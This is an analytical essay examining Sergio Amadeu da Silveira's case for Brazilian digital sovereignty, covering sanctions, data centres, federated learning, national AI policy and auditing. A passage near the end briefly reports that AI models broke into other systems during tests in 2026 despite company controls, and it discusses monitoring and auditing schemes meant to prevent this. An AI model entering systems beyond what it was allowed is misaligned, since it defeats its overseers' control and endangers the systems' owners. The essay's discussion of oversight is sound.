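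In *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, he also says that the Act makes it possible to block machines and systems anywhere in the world. This is wrong, because the Act deals with disclosure. The US government can cut off services through sanctions, which forbid American companies to deal with the people or institutions it names. It imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, in July 2025. An agency that encrypts its files and keeps the keys in Brazil is well protected against disclosure, but sanctions could still force a supplier to stop serving it.

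His favourite evidence is a French Senate hearing in June 2025. As he tells it, senators asked Microsoft's legal representative whether software and data on the company's computers in France would be subject only to French authorities, and the representative said no. The actual question was narrower. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. Amadeu omits that it had never happened, but his point still holds, because a state that wants exclusive control needs the guarantee.

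Amadeu concludes that the "sovereign clouds" US companies sell, and the Serpro and Dataprev products built on their technology, offer no real sovereignty. For disclosure, his conclusion holds only if the US supplier can access readable data. It holds if Amazon's staff can administer the system remotely, but if Serpro alone operates the machines and holds the keys, an order served on Amazon may produce nothing. The opaque contracts that Capital Digital describes make it hard for the public to know which is the case.

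### The Digital Sovereignty Index

Amadeu and Jeff Xiong, a researcher in Shanghai, have tried to measure dependence. Their index has 16 indicators in four areas, each scored from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a country has not yet treated independence in that field as a concern, 3 that it is making progress but still depends heavily on others, and 5 that it depends on others little or not at all.

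| Area | Brazil's scores in Silveira and Xiong | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Protection law 3; domestic storage 1; cross-border transfers 1; data as capital 1 | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure | Hardware 2; basic software 1; applications 2; information security 3 | 2.0 |
| Governance | Lawmaking 3; enforcement 3; technical standards 2; international rules of conduct 2 | 2.5 |
| Capacity | Research 2; university training 3; engineering 3; link to development strategy 2 | 2.5 |

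Brazil averages 2.1 across all 16 indicators and never scores above 3. Silveira and Xiong rate the United States highest overall, with one gap in the public's share of the value of data. China scores well on every indicator.

The two researchers assign the scores themselves and don't always follow their own scale. They write that Brazil's legislation on cross-border transfers could have earned a score between 2 and 3, but they give it a 1 because they consider the rules too permissive. By their definition, a 1 is for a country that hasn't begun to address the matter, whereas Brazil's data protection authority has issued transfer rules.

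At least one of their numbers is also wrong. They write that Brazil received 27,537 of slightly more than 610,000 international patents in digital fields in 2022, ranking 27th. For that ranking to be right, 26 countries would each have had to receive more than Brazil, and the total would exceed 740,000. Their low score for Brazil's research may still be fair, since information and communication technology accounted for only 8.8% of Brazil's patents between 2017 and 2020, compared with 27.9% of India's.

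The index is more useful as a list of Brazil's weaknesses than as a ranking. Its lowest average is for data, which is consistent with the emphasis Amadeu adds to Kwet's account. Silveira and Xiong also suggest closer cooperation with China to reduce reliance on US infrastructure. By their own standard, though, a ministry that moved from Amazon to Huawei would still depend on a foreign country.

### Copies, free services and the word "colonialism"

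Data differ from the gold that colonial powers took, because a company can copy a hospital's records and leave the originals in place. Amadeu answers that a society loses the ability to decide what happens to its data once they are in Big Tech's data centres. That is true of secrets, which nobody can take back, and of competitive advantage, which shrinks when a richer rival has the same data. But copying could also help Brazil. Amadeu and Avelino describe a type of localisation law that requires a copy to be kept in the country and allows others abroad. Such a law would let Brazilian researchers use the data without stopping anyone else, so a shortage of computers and funding may hold them back more than extraction does.

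People also receive something in return. Universities got email and storage, and small firms got computing power they could not have afforded to build. More than 90% of Brazilians use WhatsApp, according to Amadeu, but he argues that this exchange is less free than it looks. Many poor Brazilians have prepaid phones, and WhatsApp's owner arranged with phone companies that its messages would not count against customers' data allowances. This gave WhatsApp an advantage over rivals whose users had to pay for the connection. WhatsApp is still valuable to its users, and a fair account of extraction would have to subtract that value from what the company gains.

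Amadeu and Avelino do not attempt such an account. They write that a large part of US wealth comes from what the country extracts from the world for free or very cheaply. In testimony they quote, Robert Atkinson, head of a Washington think tank with ties to technology companies, cites an official estimate that lower barriers to data flows would add only 0.1% to 0.3% to US economic output. Atkinson considered this too low, and the estimate covers only the gain from removing barriers, not the whole value of foreign data. But nothing in the chapter supports the claim that the share is "a large part".

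Amadeu and Avelino are more convincing when they dispute claims that data restrictions harm the countries that adopt them. Researchers at Atkinson's think tank estimated that such restrictions cost China 1.7% of gross output between 2013 and 2018. Amadeu and Avelino doubt that the researchers' model could separate the effect of the rules from everything else that happened in those years. They also quote an OECD paper that found very little empirical evidence of the economic effects of localisation. Their appeal to China's fast growth is weaker, since China might have grown faster without the rules. There is also equally little evidence that localisation would make Brazil richer.

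Colonialism historically involved conquest, slavery and rule from abroad, but Brazil makes its own laws, and in 2024 its Supreme Court blocked X nationwide until the platform's owner, Elon Musk, complied. Amadeu agrees that Brazil is politically sovereign, and he relies on Quijano's distinction between colonialism and coloniality. He and Avelino also concede that their notion might seem vague without evidence. They find that evidence in Atkinson's appeals to Congress to keep foreign data flowing to US companies. Those appeals show a commercial interest, but every exporting country wants open markets, including Brazil for its soya.

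Pressure from the US government is better evidence for the comparison. In July 2025 it opened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs over Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments. A country that risks punishment for regulating foreign companies is more than a customer that made a poor choice. Even so, "dependence", the older term from the theory Amadeu builds on, describes that position without implying conquest, and his argument about the three roles would be just as strong if he used it.

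## The public and sovereign alternatives he proposes

Amadeu's remedy for dependence is digital sovereignty, which he defines in *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* as the capacity to define, develop and choose digital technologies for the purposes of a state, its society and its communities, without outside forces being able to stop it. He told the Institute of Network Cultures that this requires "a minimum level of technological autonomy", which is much less than producing all technology domestically.

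### Rival meanings of sovereignty

He models the idea on food sovereignty, the principle from peasant movements that a community has the right to choose what to plant and eat. A village that buys its rice can still be sovereign if it has the land and seed to grow something else. Likewise, a university could rent servers and remain sovereign if it could move its files elsewhere. The comparison suits software better than hardware, because programmers can copy and adapt a free program much as farmers save and breed seed, but they can't copy a GPU.

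According to Amadeu, the software association ABES, whose members include Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Amazon, advocates a "competitive" digital sovereignty quite different from his own, in which local technology develops within global innovation ecosystems. He thinks this would keep Brazil subordinate. ABES's membership is a reason for suspicion, but integration doesn't always mean subordination. Free software is itself a global ecosystem, and employees of large US companies write much of the Linux kernel. A better test of ABES's version would be whether Brazilian users could leave a foreign supplier without losing their data or systems.

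The US companies' "sovereign clouds" fall further short of his definition because, he says, the companies keep control of the data, the operation and the revenue.

Amadeu prefers a phrase used by the homeless workers' movement MTST, "popular digital sovereignty", in which communities adopt technologies and judge them for themselves. The movement runs a telecentre at one of its camps in São Paulo, and its technology group has recruited young developers, designers and data scientists. Amadeu acknowledges that the group works with whatever technology is available and has only begun to discuss free software. One of its best-known projects, a service that helps members find work, runs on WhatsApp, so Meta could change the terms or close the account even though the movement decides what the service is for.

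### Technodiversity

For Amadeu, sovereignty includes the freedom to develop a different kind of technology. He draws on *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) by Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong. Hui argues that technologies reflect the worldviews of the people who make them, and calls a worldview together with its techniques a "cosmotechnics". If there are several cosmotechnics, no single line of technical progress is right for everyone. This variety is called technodiversity. Hui also proposes a kind of diplomacy between systems of knowledge, in which they would coexist and draw on one another, with none treated as superior.

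Amadeu admits that this won't solve every problem. Western ideas spread through colonial violence as well as persuasion, so diplomacy may fail when a stronger power wants a country's resources or territory. He also sees that people could take the idea as a cultural relativism that excuses authoritarian practices.

Another problem is that his examples differ from Californian technology mainly in who runs them. The Casa de Cultura Tainã, a cultural centre in Campinas, has a free community data centre and has helped to link quilombos, communities founded by people who escaped slavery. This gives those communities more control, but they use much the same free software as everyone else. Mukurtu, a digital archive developed with Warumungu people in Australia, would be a better example because a different view of knowledge shaped its design. It lets a community's own customs determine who may see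 a photograph or hear a recording.

### From university email to public data centres

Amadeu would begin with the universities. He told Rodrigues and colleagues that Brazil could build federated data centres with a low environmental impact and use them to recover the emails, mailing lists and research repositories now held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a federated system, separate institutions run their own sites but follow common standards so the sites can work together. Email works this way, which is why two universities can exchange messages without using the same provider.

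Email is a sensible start, because the software is mature and free, and a few public universities apparently already manage without Google or Microsoft. The other universities would need storage, backups, spam filters and staff on call at night. Amadeu acknowledges that infrastructure is expensive but gives no budget or timetable. He also concedes that Brazil cannot remove the US companies from public administration at once: "There is no immediate alternative." He wants the state to replace them gradually as public services become ready.

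He expects the state to pay because he doubts that Brazilian business will. He argues that the fortunes made from coffee did not industrialise the country, so the state had to build the steel industry. He doesn't mention that Brazil built its first big state steelworks, at Volta Redonda in the 1940s, with a loan from the US Export-Import Bank. The example still supports his case, because it shows that a country can use foreign money and equipment to build something it then controls. A public data centre full of Nvidia chips would also rely on foreign equipment at the start.

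He also wants the government to use its purchasing power for national development, and the law already allows this. *Soberania Digital no Brasil*, a discussion paper that the legal scholar Luca Belli wrote for the science ministry in 2026, cites research that identifies at least seven suitable instruments in the 2021 procurement law, including contracts to develop technology that doesn't yet exist and preferences in tenders. Officials rarely use these instruments for Brazilian digital technology.

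Amadeu wants these purchases to share a basis in free software. Public projects would publish their code and document each stage of training so that outside developers could check and improve the work. He argues that sharing development lowers costs. Belli similarly recommends open alternatives to Microsoft Teams and Google Workspace, with Brazilian AI built in.

Rules on where data are kept would add little without the data centres, since an agency could comply and still rent from Amazon. Amadeu points to China, which he says lets foreign companies set up there but not take data out. China's rules are looser than that, and companies can export many kinds of data, some only after a security assessment.

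His case for low-impact data centres relies partly on faulty figures. He told Rodrigues and colleagues that data centres caused more greenhouse gas emissions than civil aviation in 2023. Generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the International Energy Agency, while aviation emits more than 900 million. Small sites also tend to be less efficient than large ones. Google reports that cooling and other overheads add about 10% to the electricity its computers use, whereas the industry average is over 50%. University machine rooms might therefore use more energy for the same work. They would reduce total energy use only if universities also stored and computed less, which Amadeu wants.

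### Smaller models instead of a Brazilian GPT

Amadeu wants statistical models that suit local needs and don't require enormous databases. He calls the pursuit of ever more computing power a dead end, and he isn't asking for a Brazilian model that matches the most capable in the world. He also wants systems that protect privacy by design and recommends federated learning for this.

In federated learning, several institutions train one model without pooling their records. For example, three hospitals might want a model that detects eye disease in scans. A coordinator sends each hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns only the updated parameters. The coordinator then averages these, weighting each hospital by its number of scans. If the hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, the new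 value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

The scans never leave the hospitals, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the returned parameters, so the hospitals would need further protection such as encryption or added noise. The method also does not determine who controls the resulting model. Google, whose researchers introduced federated learning in 2016, used it to improve word suggestions on Android keyboards. The hospitals would gain sovereignty only if a public body coordinated the training and owned the model.

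The method could also support the South American cooperation Amadeu wants, because universities in Brazil and Uruguay could train a model together while each country kept its own data. He hopes for shared infrastructure run by public bodies at several levels, not only by national governments. He admits that the rise of the far right has weakened regional cooperation and that Argentina under Javier Milei can hardly take part in collective projects.

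Federated learning works well for narrow tasks such as reading scans. Training a large language model this way is much harder, because the participants must repeatedly exchange billions of parameters and each needs powerful chips. A ministry that wants help with drafting, programming and legal research would therefore need a model trained another way.

Amadeu names no Brazilian language model in *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* or in either interview, although several exist. Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, made its first Sabiá models in 2023 by further training foreign models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. This took at most 3% of the computing used for the original training. The company's researchers reported that their best model matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 14 Portuguese test sets. Sabiá was still a generation behind, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4, and it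 depended on a foreign company publishing its model. But Sabiá shows that adapting an open model, an option Amadeu says little about, costs far less than his figures for training one from scratch.

How much Brazil would lose by using weaker models depends on the task. A modest model may sort court petitions by subject as well as a court needs. Using a model one generation behind to find security flaws in tax software could be a serious problem, especially if attackers have the better model. Amadeu doesn't attempt this comparison. A government could process sensitive records with models it runs itself and use foreign ones for public documents, but it would then remain a customer of Big Tech for some of its hardest work.

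Arcuri (2026), in *Como ter soberania digital sem uma IA nacional?*, suggests that ontologies could give Brazil some autonomy without a national model. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. A health ministry might define "patient", "diagnosis" and "prescription", and specify that every prescription must have a patient and a prescriber. If it kept these definitions and its data in an open format, it could connect them to different companies' models and change suppliers more easily, which is a large part of what Amadeu means by choice. This approach wouldn't stop the current supplier from seeing the data it processes, or help if the United States cut off access to all American suppliers.

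### Government policy by the end of 2026

The Brazilian AI Plan for 2024 to 2028 budgets about R$23 billion. Nearly R$14 billion is for innovation in companies and less than R$6 billion is for infrastructure and AI development, whereas Amadeu would put public infrastructure first. Belli, whose paper gives his own views and not the ministry's policy, considers the plan a real advance but only the start of a long process. He reports more university places in AI and related fields, and trial projects in public services. However, Brazil's supercomputing centres do not form a national network, advanced GPUs are scarce, and public bodies do not coordinate their purchases. Many projects also depend on funding that must be renewed each year.

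The government cloud run by Serpro and Dataprev offers services to about 250 federal bodies. Belli presents it as an effort to protect sensitive data but finds that Brazil's public clouds often depend on foreign technology.

Amadeu told the Institute of Network Cultures that there was "still more discourse than concrete projects". He credited Lula's government with introducing the term digital sovereignty into federal technology documents, and said it had inherited a ruined administration from Jair Bolsonaro. In his view, officials ask what would replace Amazon tomorrow, find nothing and stay with Amazon, so nobody starts the project that could replace it in five years. His verdict that there is more discourse than projects is too harsh for computing and training, where projects exist, but fair for cloud services, where the state still resells American products.

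The government's account is more favourable. In *Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória*, Bitencourt (2026) reports that João Brant, the secretary for digital policies, assessed almost four years' work positively despite resistance from Big Tech and the opposition. Brant argues that sovereignty goes far beyond regulation, yet two of the successes he cites are a law protecting children online and a Supreme Court ruling. The law partly addresses Amadeu's earlier complaint that Brazilian legal debate ignored what Big Tech does with children's data.

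The two men's priorities differ most clearly over infrastructure, where Amadeu objects to the finance ministry's plan to attract private data centres. He argues that investors already wanted to come for Brazil's renewable energy and water, while the government had no plan to build data centres for public data and universities. In September 2025 the government suspended several federal taxes on data centre equipment through a provisional measure called Redata. In return, companies had to reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the domestic market and invest in Brazilian research. These conditions would give Brazilian users more capacity but leave ownership unchanged. Provisional measures lapse unless Congress approves them in time. Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that the deputy in charge of the AI bill, Aguinaldo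 Ribeiro, was still calling for a separate incentives bill in June 2026.

Lula won re-election in October. James Görgen and Victor Cravo, writing on the legal news site JOTA, saw a chance to give Brazil a system able to carry out its whole digital agenda.

### What regulation can and cannot do

Amadeu supports regulation but doesn't expect it to end dependence, and he thinks Europeans are discovering this. A law forbidding a company to misuse a hospital's records doesn't give the hospital another place to store them. Belli agrees that regulation is necessary but insufficient. He warns that Brazil could copy Europe's rules without building anything of its own, and end up regulating imported technology superficially.

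The Senate passed the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. Amadeu complains that it does not defend digital or data sovereignty, address where data are stored or protect people enough from mass surveillance. The Senate's text does restrict live facial recognition in public places, but with exceptions for criminal investigations, arrest warrants and people caught committing serious crimes. His criticism on surveillance largely holds, because those exceptions cover much of what the police want to use the technology for.

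The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate before any vote. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a delay until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The bill was apparently still pending in December.

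Amadeu's strongest demand is for "full auditability", meaning that society should be able to examine models, their training process and the databases behind them. He argues that transparency now requires auditability, just as freedom of expression required a free press in the 19th century. An auditor with such access could check whether a benefits system wrongly rejects poor applicants more often than others, even without interpreting every parameter. But training data contain personal information and copyrighted text, so the law would have to specify who may see them and under what conditions, and Amadeu doesn't say who should have access.

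He applied the same standard to an agreement announced at the White House on 29 September 2026. IstoÉ's *Autorregulação da IA de Trump é carta branca a big tech* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and X agreed to a voluntary scheme with the Trump administration. The companies would use internal controls to monitor their models, partly to stop the models from entering other systems in unintended ways, and independent auditors would check the companies. Amadeu called it irresponsible to leave democratic control of AI to the corporations that develop it. He also said the agreement added nothing important because the companies already monitor their models. He was particularly worried about partnerships between Big Tech and drug companies, and about people using AI to diagnose themselves or choose medicines.

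The break-ins during tests earlier in 2026 happened despite the companies' existing internal controls, which is a reason to strengthen those controls. It is also a reason not to rely on the companies alone, and Amadeu is right about that.

He asked how far an auditor paid by the company would go in criticizing it if that might displease its shareholders. Financial auditing has the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress let companies go on paying their auditors but created a public board to inspect and discipline them. Letting companies pay their auditors can therefore be tolerable when somebody independent supervises the auditors, which a voluntary agreement does not ensure. Alternatively, a regulator could choose the auditors and charge the companies a fee to pay them.

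### Public data under a hostile government

Amadeu acknowledges that more public control over data also puts more data within reach of future governments. He told the Institute of Network Cultures that cameras could follow his steps through São Paulo, and that he did not want to be "watched by enemies who might be in power". He fears the far right most, but notes that the states of Ceará and Bahia adopted facial recognition under governors from Lula's Workers' Party. He said that if a camera misidentified him in his middle-class neighbourhood, probably nothing would happen to him because he is an older white man, but that the same error could be fatal in a poor district.

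Federated data centres offer some protection, because a government would have to obtain records from many institutions instead of one. Brazilian universities have constitutional autonomy and could refuse unlawful requests. But the federal government funds many of them, and Bolsonaro several times appointed rectors who had not come first in their universities' selections. Encryption would help if the universities held the keys, though a court could still order them to hand over readable data. Storing records with Amazon would not avoid this problem, since Brazilian courts can also give orders to its Brazilian subsidiary.

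The safest course is not to collect sensitive data at all, but this conflicts with treating data as a national resource. Amadeu describes a data exchange in Shanghai, where companies trade data under Chinese rules on privacy and anonymisation. He asks whether Brazil should follow that path and whether society should forbid the collection of certain data, but he answers neither question. Hospitals need detailed records to train a good diagnostic model, but a hostile government could use the same records to find women who have had abortions, which are illegal in Brazil in most circumstances.
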